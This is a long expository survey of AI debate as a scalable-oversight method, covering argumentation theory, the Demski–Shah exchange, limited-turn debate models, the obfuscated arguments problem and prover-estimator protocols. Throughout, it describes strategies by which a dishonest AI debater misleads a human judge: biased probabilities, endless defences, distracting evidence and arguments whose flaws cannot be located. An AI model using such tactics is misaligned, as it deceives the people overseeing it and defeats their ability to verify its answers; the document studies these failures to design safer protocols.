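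In a debate, the figures may come from a party with an interest in the outcome. Suppose the true values are a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so the claim's probability at the limit is 0.5. A debater who raises both figures by 0.05 at every step gets 0.15/0.2, or 0.75. An opponent who lowers both by the same amount gets 0.25. Few judges could say whether a reason makes a claim 90% or 95% likely, but here the outcome of the debate depends on it. By Atkinson and Peijnenburg's general formula, if a and b are known only to within certain ranges, the limit lies between the values for the lowest and highest figures.

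A single wrong figure does much less harm than a bias repeated at every step, because its effect fades with distance from the conclusion. Overstating both probabilities by 0.05 at the first step raises the conclusion's probability by 0.05, but doing so ten steps further back raises it by only about 0.005. The effect of the chain's end point fades in the same way. The greater harm from repeated bias matches Buhl and colleagues' concern, in their safety case for debate, that systematic errors in human judgement are more dangerous than random ones.

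The opponent can expose such a bias by building a rival chain. If one debater's chain gives a claim a probability of 0.75 and the other's gives its denial 0.75, at least one of the conditional probabilities must be wrong, because the probabilities of a claim and its denial have to add up to 1. The judge still can't tell from this conflict which figure to distrust, and if every figure is off by only a little, no single step will look wrong.

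The judge can then ask the debater to defend a conditional probability like any other claim. For the bacteria, that would lead to laboratory records, which a judge might be able to check. For a claim such as "a company that hides one safety report probably hides others", there may be no records, and the debater's next reason will introduce two more probabilities.

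## Circular and endless arguments in the logic of debate games

A judge who cannot assign a probability to each step of an argument can still work out what follows from the argument's structure. Logicians and computer scientists have done this for claims that support one another in a circle and for endless series of objections. In both cases, the structure often allows more than one consistent verdict. Choosing between them means choosing a burden of proof, the rule that determines which side loses if a matter stays unsettled.

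### Least and greatest fixed points

Suppose a judge has only two rules about the claims p and q:

- p if q
- q if p

For example, p might be the claim that a witness is honest and q the claim that the witness's diary is accurate, when the judge knows nothing else about either. Applying the rules to a set of accepted claims gives a new set containing every claim whose condition the old set meets. If the two sets are the same, that set is a fixed point of the rules.

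| Claims the judge accepts | Claims the rules then give | Fixed point? |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Yes |
| p only | q only | No |
| q only | p only | No |
| p and q | p and q | Yes |

The least fixed point is the smallest of these sets, which here is empty. A judge finds it by starting with no claims and adding only those the rules require. Neither claim is added, because each can be added only after the other. The greatest fixed point is the largest set, which here contains both claims. To find it, the judge starts with all the claims and removes only those the rules don't support. Both claims remain because they support each other.

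If the judge could check the diary against hotel receipts, q would need no further condition. Both claims would then also be in the least fixed point, and the two methods would agree.

An endless chain of claims gives the same result as the circle. Suppose the first claim holds if the second does, the second holds if the third does, and so on without end. The least fixed point then contains none of these claims, and the greatest contains all of them. As long as each rule has finitely many conditions, the least fixed point contains exactly the claims that have a well-founded argument from something the judge accepts outright. A judge who uses the least fixed point therefore asks debaters for what a foundationalist would.

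The greatest fixed point suits coherentists and infinitists better, but it can contain contradictions. Suppose the judge also has the rules "not-p if not-q" and "not-q if not-p". The greatest fixed point now contains p, q and the denials of both. This is a simple case of the rival-systems objection to coherentism. To be consistent, a judge who accepts self-supporting claims must still choose between p and q together and their denials together, and the rules give no reason to prefer either pair.

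### Dung's graphs of attacking arguments

Debaters also attack each other's arguments. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) tried to make precise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". The theory omits the content of the arguments and uses only a graph of which arguments attack which.

In Dung's opening example, officials from two countries at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first says that the other government refuses to recognise his own. The second replies that the refusal is mutual. Each argument attacks the other, so neither side is ahead. The first official then calls the other government terrorist, which would justify refusing to recognise it. This attacks the second official's reply, and if nobody answers it, the first official wins.

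Dung's main definitions are:

- A set of arguments **defends** an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is **admissible** if its members do not attack one another and it defends all of them.
- A **preferred** set is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set.
- The **grounded** set is the least fixed point of the step that takes a set and returns every argument the set defends.

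To build the grounded set, the judge starts with no arguments. An empty set defends only the arguments that nothing attacks, so the judge adds these first, then the arguments they defend, and so on. In the quarrel between the officials, the judge adds the charge of terrorism first and the first official's original complaint second. The only preferred set contains the same two arguments.

Several works, including *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks*, note that every graph has exactly one grounded set and at least one preferred set, though either may be empty. Three simple patterns show that the two readings can give different results.

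| Pattern of attacks | Grounded set | Preferred sets |
|---|---|---|
| A and B attack each other | Empty | Two: A alone, and B alone |
| A₁ attacks A₀, A₂ attacks A₁, A₃ attacks A₂ | A₁ and A₃ | One: A₁ and A₃ |
| The same chain, continued without end | Empty | Two: all the even-numbered arguments, and all the odd-numbered ones |

Dung's example of the first pattern concerns Richard Nixon. Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was. These two arguments attack each other, so neither is unattacked and the grounded set is empty. But each argument defends itself by attacking its only attacker, so each forms a preferred set by itself. A set containing both would also defend its members, but Dung excludes it by requiring that the members of an admissible set do not attack one another.

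In the finite chain, nothing attacks A₃, so it stands. It defeats A₂, which leaves A₁ standing, and A₁ defeats A₀. Adding an argument A₄ that attacks A₃ would reverse all four verdicts. The opening argument survives only if an even number of arguments follow it, so whoever speaks last wins. This is the right result if nobody could have answered the last argument. If the debate stopped because time ran out, the result depends on where the limit fell. The last-word problem is that a debate judge often cannot tell these two cases apart.

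In the endless chain, every argument has an attacker, so a judge who uses the grounded reading accepts none of them. The preferred reading allows two complete and opposite verdicts. One accepts all the even-numbered arguments, because A₂ defends A₀ against A₁, A₄ defends A₂ against A₃, and so on. The other accepts all the odd-numbered arguments in the same way. Hearing more of the chain does not help the judge choose between them, because the part not yet heard always has the same structure as the whole chain.

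Dung proved that these disagreements cannot arise in a well-founded graph, which is one without an infinite sequence of arguments that each attack the one before. In such a graph, the grounded set is also the only preferred set. Two arguments that attack each other are enough to violate the condition, since the sequence can alternate between them forever. The two kinds of set can still agree when the condition fails. They agree in the officials' quarrel, which contains a circle, because an unanswered argument from outside the circle defeats one of the arguments in it.

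In some graphs, no argument is acceptable even under the preferred reading. If A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A, defending any one of them requires accepting another that it attacks. Dung compares this to a love triangle in which each person prefers the next, so no pairing is stable. He holds that the reasoning in such a case need not be faulty, because some real problems have no stable solution. In the basic debate game, however, the judge would still have to name a winner.

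### Well-founded arguments with no fixed length

A well-founded graph can still be too deep for any debate with a set number of turns. Andrews and San Mauro's *On the Complexity of the Grounded Semantics for Infinite Argumentation Frameworks* (2025) studies how many steps it takes to build the grounded set. This takes at most n steps in a graph with n arguments, but it can take more than any finite number of steps in an infinite graph.

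One of their constructions can be described as a debate. Suppose an opponent can choose from infinitely many objections to a claim, and the claim's defender needs one exchange to answer the first objection, two for the second, three for the third, and so on. Whichever objection the opponent picks, the debate ends and the claim stands. The claim belongs in the grounded set, but it can enter only after every objection has been defeated, which takes infinitely many steps and then one more to add the claim. Any limit on the number of exchanges fixed in advance, whether 100 or a million, would therefore cut off some debates that the honest side would have won.

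Andrews and San Mauro also prove that, for infinite graphs that a computer program can describe, no algorithm can always decide whether an argument is in the grounded set. For these graphs the problem is as hard as the other standard ones, whereas for finite graphs it is one of the easy ones. Real debaters produce only finitely many arguments, so this does not limit them directly. But it does show how much we leave out when we assume that arguments end without specifying how soon.

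### Which arguments a player may repeat

Each reading of a graph has a matching discussion game, and the games differ in who may repeat an argument. In *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion*, Caminada describes the game for the preferred reading. A defender claims to hold a reasonable position that includes a certain argument. A questioner names an argument that attacks the position and asks on what grounds the defender rejects that argument. The defender must answer with an argument that attacks the questioner's argument.

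The questioner may return to any of the defender's earlier statements but may not ask the same question twice, because the defender has already answered it. The defender may repeat an answer, since one argument can counter several attacks. The defender loses if they have no answer or must accept an argument that their own position rejects.

In the dispute about Nixon, the defender might begin by arguing that he was a pacifist because he was a Quaker. The questioner asks about the argument that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. The defender rejects it by repeating that he was a Quaker, and the questioner has nothing new to ask. The defender wins, but would also have won by starting from the opposite argument. Winning this game therefore shows that a position can be held without contradiction, but not that it is better than its rivals.

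The standard game for the grounded reading reverses the rule, so the defender may not repeat an argument but the challenger may. A defender of either side of the Nixon dispute loses, because the only answer to the first challenge is to repeat the opening argument. Caminada explains the grounded set by a similar condition. Every argument in it must have defenders other than itself, and those defenders must meet the same condition without relying on the argument they defend. Arguments that nothing attacks get the number 1, the arguments they defeat get 2, the arguments this rescues get at least 3, and so on. An argument that can only defend itself never gets a finite number.

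Banning the defender from repeating claims stops a circular defence if the judge can recognise the repetition. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, point out that software can block an exact repetition, but someone has to judge whether a debater is making an old point in new words. Repetition is harder to recognise in a large web of claims, because a debater may make dozens of different claims before returning to the first. The ban has no effect on an endless chain of claims, because none of them repeats.

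### Demski's assumption that bad arguments have defeaters

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski tried to defend debate without assuming weak factored cognition, the idea that every correct answer has a decomposition tree that people can check. He starts from AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that if an outcome would be terrible by human standards, there is some way to explain to a person why. Demski calls such an explanation a defeater and extends the idea to arguments, proposing that every bad argument has a defeater. Because a defeater is itself an argument, every bad defeater has one too. Demski argues that it is hard to see what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way that nobody could describe.

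The judge in this version of debate assesses each statement as it is made, assuming that nobody will defeat it. A player who seems to defeat the previous statement gains one point, and the player who made that statement loses two. Players lose no points for conceding.

In Demski's example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues. This convinces the judge, so the first system's score is −2 and the second's is +1. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. This also convinces the judge, and both scores become −1. The second system then concedes.

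The penalty is larger than the reward so that a player who has been caught out will stop. Suppose each statement has a 10% chance of being the last, and an honest opponent always refutes a lie if there is time. If a lie earned one point and the penalty for a refuted lie were also one point, lying would gain 0.1 points on average, so a losing player would do better to keep lying in the hope of getting the last word. With a two-point penalty, a lie loses 0.8 points on average.

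Rohin Shah, commenting on the essay, found a fault in this scheme. The first player could open with a lie. The second might know an honest defeater but expect the first to answer it with another convincing lie, in which case the second would lose two points. Conceding at once would then be safer, and the first player would win with an unchallenged lie. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem.

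### The endless defence of 2 + 2 = 5

Shah argued that the honest player already wins ordinary zero-sum debate if three conditions hold: the correct answer has a finite tree the judge can check, the debate can go on as long as necessary, and each player must dispute a specific part of the other's argument. The opponent must either concede or keep disputing sub-answers. Because the tree is finite, the debate eventually reaches a claim the judge can verify, and the honest player wins.

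Honesty is then an equilibrium strategy for the first player, meaning that the player cannot do better by switching to another. If both players choose their answers at the same time, an honest player wins at least half the time. No strategy can guarantee more than that in a symmetric zero-sum game, so honesty is an equilibrium there too.

Demski replied that the opponent might refuse to go down the honest player's tree. Suppose the question is what 2 + 2 equals. The honest player says 4, because 2 − 1 is 1, 2 + 1 is 3, and 1 + 3 is 4. The dishonest player says 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. When the honest player asks which of the three steps is wrong, the dishonest player claims not to know. The dishonest player says that the honest argument might be enormous, but something in it must be wrong because the argument for 5 is sound, and then asks which step of the argument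 for 5 is wrong.

If the debate follows the dishonest player's argument, it never ends:

- 2 + 2 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 6.
- 2 + 3 = 6, because 2 + 4 = 7.
- 2 + 4 = 7, because 2 + 5 = 8.

Every sum in this argument is wrong, even though each inference is valid. People can add such small numbers themselves, so the example stands for questions where the judge can't independently check any of the claims. The dishonest player always moves to larger numbers because the same reasoning run downwards would go from 2 + 2 = 5 to 2 + 1 = 4 and then to 2 + 0 = 3, which anyone can see is false.

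The true answer could also have an endless defence, since 2 + 2 is 4 if 2 + 3 is 5, and so on, but it has a finite defence as well. The true sum is therefore in the least fixed point of the rules of arithmetic, while 2 + 2 = 5, which has only an endless defence, is in the greatest fixed point but not the least.

The honest player can ask how long the dishonest player's argument will be. In a debate of unlimited length, any definite answer would eventually expose the dishonest player. But if the debate might stop at any moment, the dishonest player can name a number too large to reach or avoid the question. Demski therefore accepted Shah's proof only with the assumption that the players must go down the honest tree, or that the judge treats repeated evasion as a sign of lying.

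Shah preferred rules that require each player to answer the other's argument. Demski pointed out that one published set of such rules let a malicious player choose which objection to pursue, so the debate could still go down an endless tree of arguments. Shah suggested following both players' arguments in parallel, which would only double the work, and Demski agreed that this would be easy to add. Following both would help because the honest player's argument ends at a claim the judge can check, if the debate is long enough to reach it.

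### When every claim has a defeater

Both proposals depend on honest arguments coming to an end. Demski had allowed that every argument, including every honest one, might have a reply that would convince the judge. Shah argued that in that case, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium. The players would see a game in which every statement has a defeater, and nothing in its structure would distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones. For any honest strategy, there would be an equally good one that is sometimes dishonest.

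This is the endless chain in Dung's graphs, where the even-numbered and odd-numbered arguments are equally defensible. Shah expected that either the first player would say something and the second would concede, or each would keep giving an arbitrary defeater of the last statement until the debate ended and the last speaker won. If all arguments ended well within the debate's length, the honest player would always get the last word. If most ended but some did not, honesty would usually be the better strategy, though a player could sometimes do equally well by lying.

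Demski acknowledged in a note added to the essay that the case for the unequal scores was weak. Zero-sum scoring does have an honest equilibrium, in which the first player tells the truth and the second concedes. But Demski thought this equilibrium was fragile, because a second player who was going to lose anyway would do no worse by lying. Training could easily produce players that were honest except when honesty would require them to concede.

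On a separate point, Shah tried to show that Demski's assumption implies weak factored cognition by building a tree in which an answer stands if its best defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on. Demski objected that the judge would have to trust that a given defeater was the best one available. Some correct answers might also have no convincing argument. Shah conceded that the implication did not hold.

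The remaining claim in Demski's proposal was that convincing lies might always exist but be harder to find than honest refutations, so a system in training might settle into honesty before it learned to lie well. With a reward of one point and a penalty of two, challenging a lie is worthwhile only if the challenge is more than twice as likely to succeed as the liar's reply. A challenge that succeeds 80% of the time would be worth making against a reply that succeeds 30% of the time, but not against one that succeeds 50% of the time.

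Some lies are easier than others, so a general guarantee would require even the easiest lie to meet this standard. Shah agreed that such an argument could be made. Demski ended the exchange somewhat less confident in debate, because it would be hard to show that training has this property. The case for debate could therefore rest on honest arguments ending in something nobody can defeat, or on lies being reliably harder to find, but logic alone cannot establish either.

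### Worldviews built to be consistent

A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on obfuscated arguments made a related objection. People argue most where their worldviews conflict, and worldviews are "constructed to be nearly self-consistent". Wrong beliefs come in sets, so when one leads to a contradiction, people use the others to explain it away. People with different worldviews will therefore never settle their differences by comparing proofs step by step.

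The commenter's example is the argument that God cannot explain the complexity of life, because God would have to be more complex still. One Christian tradition, which the commenter traces to Plato, holds that God is perfectly simple, that simple things are more powerful than complex ones, and that a thing's powers come from its essence rather than its parts. Someone who believes this has a reason to reject the step that looks strongest to an atheist. Another reader answered that the Christian could say the same about the commenter, since all arguments rest on assumptions that nobody has proved.

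In Dung's terms, a worldview that can answer every attack with its own arguments is an admissible set, and every admissible set is part of some preferred set. Two opposed worldviews can both be preferred, and each would then win the discussion game in which its defender may repeat answers. A judge who uses the grounded reading would accept neither until someone produced an argument that no one could answer. It is hard to think of a checkable claim that would serve as such an argument for the question about God.

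Debate may still help with a worldview that is only "nearly" admissible, because an opposing debater is supposed to find its few inconsistencies. Many worldviews also include claims about prices, crime or health that a judge could compare with evidence. But Dung's theory takes the attacks as given, whereas people with different worldviews often disagree about whether one argument attacks another. The judge's own worldview may also affect whether an objection seems decisive or irrelevant.

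Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, model debaters who each hold a complete position, which assigns "true" or "false" to every proposition in dispute. Three propositions therefore give eight possible positions. The argument "p, therefore q" rules out every position on which p is true and q is false. A debater whose position has been ruled out moves to a remaining one that requires changing the fewest beliefs.

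Some ways of arguing never force anyone to change their position, even if every argument is valid. For instance, a debater can argue from premises that one side rejects to conclusions that the other side already accepts. The most productive strategies derive something that one debater denies from premises that the same debater believes. Handfield and colleagues find that groups usually reach the most accurate beliefs when at least one debater argues this way. Accuracy is much lower when both debaters use strategies that protect existing beliefs.

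In the basic model, such an argument exists against every position that contains a false belief, however well its parts fit together. This would answer the commenter only if both debaters recognised a good argument when they heard it, and the commenter's complaint is that they do not. When Handfield and colleagues allow debaters to accept some bad arguments, the debaters can rule out the truth, and less aggressive strategies do better in long debates. The debaters in the model also want to keep their beliefs and to learn the truth, while AI debaters are trained to win over a judge.

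### When a limited debate favours the truth

Neither Dung's graphs nor the exchange between Demski and Shah includes a model of the facts the debaters argue about. Kovařík and Carey set Dung's approach aside because it takes the structure of the arguments as given, and they wanted to study how arguments relate to an underlying world.

In their main model, the world is a long list of features, and the correct answer depends on some of them. Two debaters who know every feature each answer with a number between 0 and 1. They then take turns revealing features, N each. They do not lie about the features, because the judge could check any one and would penalise a lie. The judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them perfectly. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. A debater's best answer is therefore one the judge is likely to end up believing, whether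 or not it is true.

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With even one more feature, the debate's answer can be as wrong as possible in the worst case, and for some questions the average error is one half, no better than always answering 0.5. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause problems for debate.

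**Unfair questions** need a longer argument on one side than on the other. Suppose a machine is safe only if ten parts all work, and the judge gives each part an even chance of working. A debater with five turns can show that five parts work, which raises the judge's probability that the machine is safe from about 0.001 to about 0.03. Even if all ten parts do work, the judge is still almost certain that the machine is unsafe, so the opponent can win just by talking about something else.

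The answer to an unstable question can depend on any single feature. Suppose ten switches are all on, but the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being on. The debate is about whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. At first the judge is 91% sure that it is even. When a debater reveals one switch that is on, the judge becomes 92% sure that it is odd. Revealing a second makes the judge 93% sure that it is even. Each reveal changes the judge's answer and makes the judge more confident. If the debate has fewer than ten turns, the last speaker can get the verdict they want by either revealing another switch or saying something irrelevant.

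Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that a debate could end before the judge's opinion had settled. That happens here even though the judge is perfectly rational and no statement is false. The judge's confidence does not protect against this failure, because the judge was highly confident at every point.

**Distracting evidence** lets a dishonest debater waste the honest debater's time. The dishonest debater points to an unlikely problem that would make the honest answer false. The problem has a fix, but the judge does not know about it until the honest debater uses a turn to reveal it. If the fix has five parts, the honest debater needs five turns to answer one dishonest statement. A dishonest debater with enough such problems can keep the honest debater busy until the judge runs out of patience.

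These failures come from having too few turns. Circular or endless reasoning does not cause them, because every statement in this model is a claim the judge can check. Real debaters can also commit to a broad claim, such as that a patch in a photograph is a dog's ear, but the model leaves this out. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are probably essential to debate's success, because they let an opponent test a large claim by checking one small part of it. Their results therefore do not show that ordinary debates need a turn for every relevant fact.

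Debate does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. Each side then brings its strongest points first, and their effects on the odds multiply. The order of speaking makes no difference, and there is a single best answer for both debaters to give. The judge can also stop early if the remaining points could not change the winner. For example, if a debater's latest point only doubled the odds and the debater has three turns left, the remaining points can multiply the odds by at most eight.

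A short debate can also come close to the truth when each feature matters half as much as the one before. Kovařík and Carey prove this for debaters who reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time. The error is at most 1/32 of the range of possible answers after 25 rounds, and at most 1/1,024 after 100 rounds.

They also propose running the debate again with the speaking order reversed, a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. If the debaters' scores change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. The test would detect the problem in the debate about the switches, where the last speaker always wins, but not in the debate about the machine, where the judge reaches the same wrong answer whoever speaks first.

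## Complexity proofs about arguments too long to check

Kovařík and Carey's debaters know every fact relevant to their question. Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a debater may be sure that an opponent's argument contains a mistake without being able to find it. Such an argument can make debate fail as surely as an endless one, even if it is finite, not circular and built entirely on claims the judge can check.

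### Two cases that neither side can fault

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly tell that such a number is composite, meaning it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. Nobody has found the two primes for RSA-2048.

Suppose an honest debater, Bob, and a dishonest one, Alice, are asked whether RSA-2048 is composite. Bob says it is, because a standard test gives that result. He defends the test in two steps, claiming that a certain lemma is true and that, if it is, the test is always right about composite numbers. Alice says RSA-2048 is not composite, also in two steps, claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. She chooses X so that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to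 be on either side.

Bob knows that at least one of Alice's steps is false, but to say which, he would need to know roughly where a factor lies. If he could reliably work that out at every split, he could factor the number. So he can only say that her case contains an error somewhere, and Alice can say the same about his.

Splitting the argument further doesn't help Bob. The smaller factor must be below the square root of RSA-2048, which is about 10³⁰⁸. Roughly 1,000 halvings would narrow that range to a single number, and the judge could then test whether it divides RSA-2048. But if Bob has to guess at each halving, his chance of reaching the factor is about one in 10³⁰⁸. In practice the debate will always end at a number that isn't a factor, and the judge will find that Alice was right about that number.

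Alice's argument meets three of the four assumptions that the debate proposals rely on. Its paths end, and the judge can check its leaves and each step from one level to the next. It fails only the fourth assumption, that an opponent can find the flaw. A foundationalist would not object to the argument's structure.

Whichever debater is honest, the judge sees much the same long argument, with one side saying that errors in it are too unlikely to matter and the other saying that it must contain one. Spot checks barely help. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all are right or that exactly one is wrong. Checking one step at random and finding it right raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to about 50.03%. The judge would have to check about 950 steps to be 95% sure.

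Barnes and Christiano do not think the RSA example would defeat a real debate, because the two cases look so different. Bob could explain that if the proof behind his test contained a mistake, someone would probably have found it, whereas nobody would expect to find a factor of RSA-2048 by looking. One reader of their report asked why the judge could not check all of Bob's proof. The proof is short enough that the judge probably could.

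They are more worried about questions on which the honest argument is also long and would fail if one step were wrong. They report seeing such cases in their physics debates between people, and point out that some incorrect mathematical proofs have passed as correct for years. An expert might find an opponent's argument suspicious but have no reason the judge could follow. A reply to a reader of the report gives the example of someone who has solved many physics problems and may feel that a certain approach will make things messy, without being able to say why.

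### From PSPACE to MA

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. Under the same assumption, Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, by letting debaters question separate copies of each other. They did not expect real debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they hoped that an AI system's own compact understanding of a problem would guide it through an enormous argument written in terms people can follow.

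The obfuscated arguments problem undermines that hope. If a debater can only search for a flaw at random, the judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the search to succeed, or if it would take many flaws to make the argument fail. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

MA stands for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin is powerful but untrustworthy, and writes a single proof. Arthur has little time but can toss coins, and checks it. A problem is in MA if there is a fast randomised checker for which:

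- when the true answer is yes, some proof of polynomial length makes the checker accept with probability above 2/3;
- when the true answer is no, every such proof makes the checker accept with probability below 1/3.

MA resembles NP, except that the checker may use chance. It lies inside PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it is far smaller.

Merlin has no opponent. Barnes and Christiano note that if developers can check that many steps, they could drop the elaborate debate, have both systems write out their whole arguments, and run a model trained to imitate human judgement over every step. A reader proposed something similar: each debater first writes a full argument, and the opponent quotes the passages that seem unsupported. The reply was that this was close to how they would run debates in practice, but would work only for arguments short enough to write down.

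Barnes and Christiano believe, but do not prove, that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check in this way.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept that someone must be able to write the argument out, and ask how little human judgement is then enough. Their simplest protocol has three steps:

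1. Alice writes out every step of her argument.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and whatever it directly depends on. Alice wins if the step is right.

An honest Bob can find any mistake in Alice's argument by working through the steps himself, and if there is no mistake, a dishonest Bob can't win by choosing a step to challenge. When a problem takes T steps to solve, the honest debater needs at most on the order of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however large T is. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. For arguments of this kind, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore prove the central claim that Irving and colleagues made without proof, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

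One intended use is reviewing documents such as contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Under this protocol, a lawyer reviewing a contract drafted by an AI system reads only the passage that Bob disputes, instead of every line.

People often disagree about such passages, so a second protocol treats human judgement as the answer of a randomly chosen person. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she estimates a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the organisers ask a sample of people, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

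This version works only if small errors in such estimates have a small effect on the conclusion. A survey's average hardly changes if one person's answer is wrong. But if the question is whether the number of people who said yes is odd or even, one wrong answer reverses the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If no estimate is off by more than ε, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than Kε. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². They checked a version of the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

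The drawback of both protocols is that somebody has to write everything down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this may be impossible even when an AI system's own reasoning is short, for example when the system uses a rule of thumb based on all of its training data.

Debaters might try to save work by expanding only the part in dispute. Suppose an AI system's reasoning takes 1,000 steps, and each step needs 1,000 more to justify it to a person. The full argument has a million steps. If Alice writes out the short version, Bob disputes one step, and Alice then justifies only that one, she writes just 2,000 steps. But Bob must choose a step before he has seen the justification for any of them. If he knows that one of the 1,000 is wrong but not which one, he can be sure of finding the mistake only if Alice expands them all, which is the obfuscated arguments problem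 again.

The same post suggests a partial remedy: Bob can set Alice a similar problem whose answer he secretly knows. In the RSA debate, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she pretends to know, he can expose her. One reader objected that she could simply say she didn't know. The reply conceded that nobody had yet found a way to show that the two problems were similar enough for her answer to count as evidence. For some kinds of problem, making up an example with a known answer is also infeasible.

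### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the current version. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely they are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, her reward is proportional to his error. At the last level, human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

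In the RSA debate, Bob could say that exactly one of the two halves of the disputed range contains the smaller factor, and that it is equally likely to be either half. This is consistent with his view that the number is composite. Alice can't exploit his estimates because she doesn't know which half contains the factor.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a simple general case in which one of q sub-claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever one Alice pursues is probably true, so his estimate for it is off by only 1/q. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, he is off by at most 1/q². With ten sub-claims at each level, his error is 0.1 and then at most 0.01, and Alice's reward shrinks as his error does. The burden of proof therefore moves to Alice, who gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither side can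 locate.

A dishonest prover, Bob, can make the task of an honest prover, Alice, harder by casting a little doubt on everything. Suppose Alice's claim is true and depends on 100 sub-claims, all true and all necessary. Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true but says that exactly one must be false, which would make Alice's claim certainly false. Each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can gain very little by attacking any one of them.

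To prevent this, an honest Alice needs a stable argument. A step is ρ-stable if, when each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. If the conclusion depends on every one of 100 sub-claims, ρ is 100, but it can be much smaller if the conclusion would still hold without several of them.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities, which describe how likely one sub-claim is given others. The July 2026 version instead limits the error in each sub-claim taken alone. Three of the authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and corrected the mistake.

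The corrected theorem covers honest and dishonest provers separately. If Alice has a stable argument with d levels and can answer every question in it, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average by answering honestly, whatever Bob does. Whether or not her argument is stable, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly. A dishonest Alice gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument, but an honest Alice who can find only an unstable one may lose, which makes the method less useful.

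Bob's strategy needs only moderately more computing power than Alice's if she divides each claim into very few parts. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts. This factor is 64 for two parts, 32,768 for five and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable strategy exists, but constructing it requires the right answers to the questions, which nobody has, so training would have to find it another way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he is always close to his best reply. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, and the answer to any particular one may be wrong.

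### Checking one sub-claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that handles the same class of arguments with simpler rules. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few of them, she loses at once. Otherwise, the debate moves on to a sub-claim that Bob picks at random, with probabilities set by a formula, so he never has to know which sub-claims are false.

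In their example, a statistical assumption needs the support of most published papers. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them, or two thirds, support it. If there is no majority, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, his chance of catching her is at least 17/66, just over 1/4. When Alice falsely claims two thirds, his chance is at least 1/4 for any number of papers, because she must have misreported at least 1/6 of the total, which is 1/4 of the papers she counted as support.

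If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one misreported paper is enough to make her claim of a majority false. Bob would have a 1/50 chance of finding it by checking one of the 50 at random, and he would have to check all 50 to be sure.

| Papers Alice counts in favour, out of 99 | Fewest she must have misreported if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds a misreported paper | Sensitivity |
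|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

The last column gives the fractional block sensitivity, ρ, which measures how easily errors in the sub-claims could reverse the conclusion. Each sub-claim gets a weight of zero or more. If reversing all the sub-claims in a set would reverse the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition. With 66 papers in favour, each of them gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

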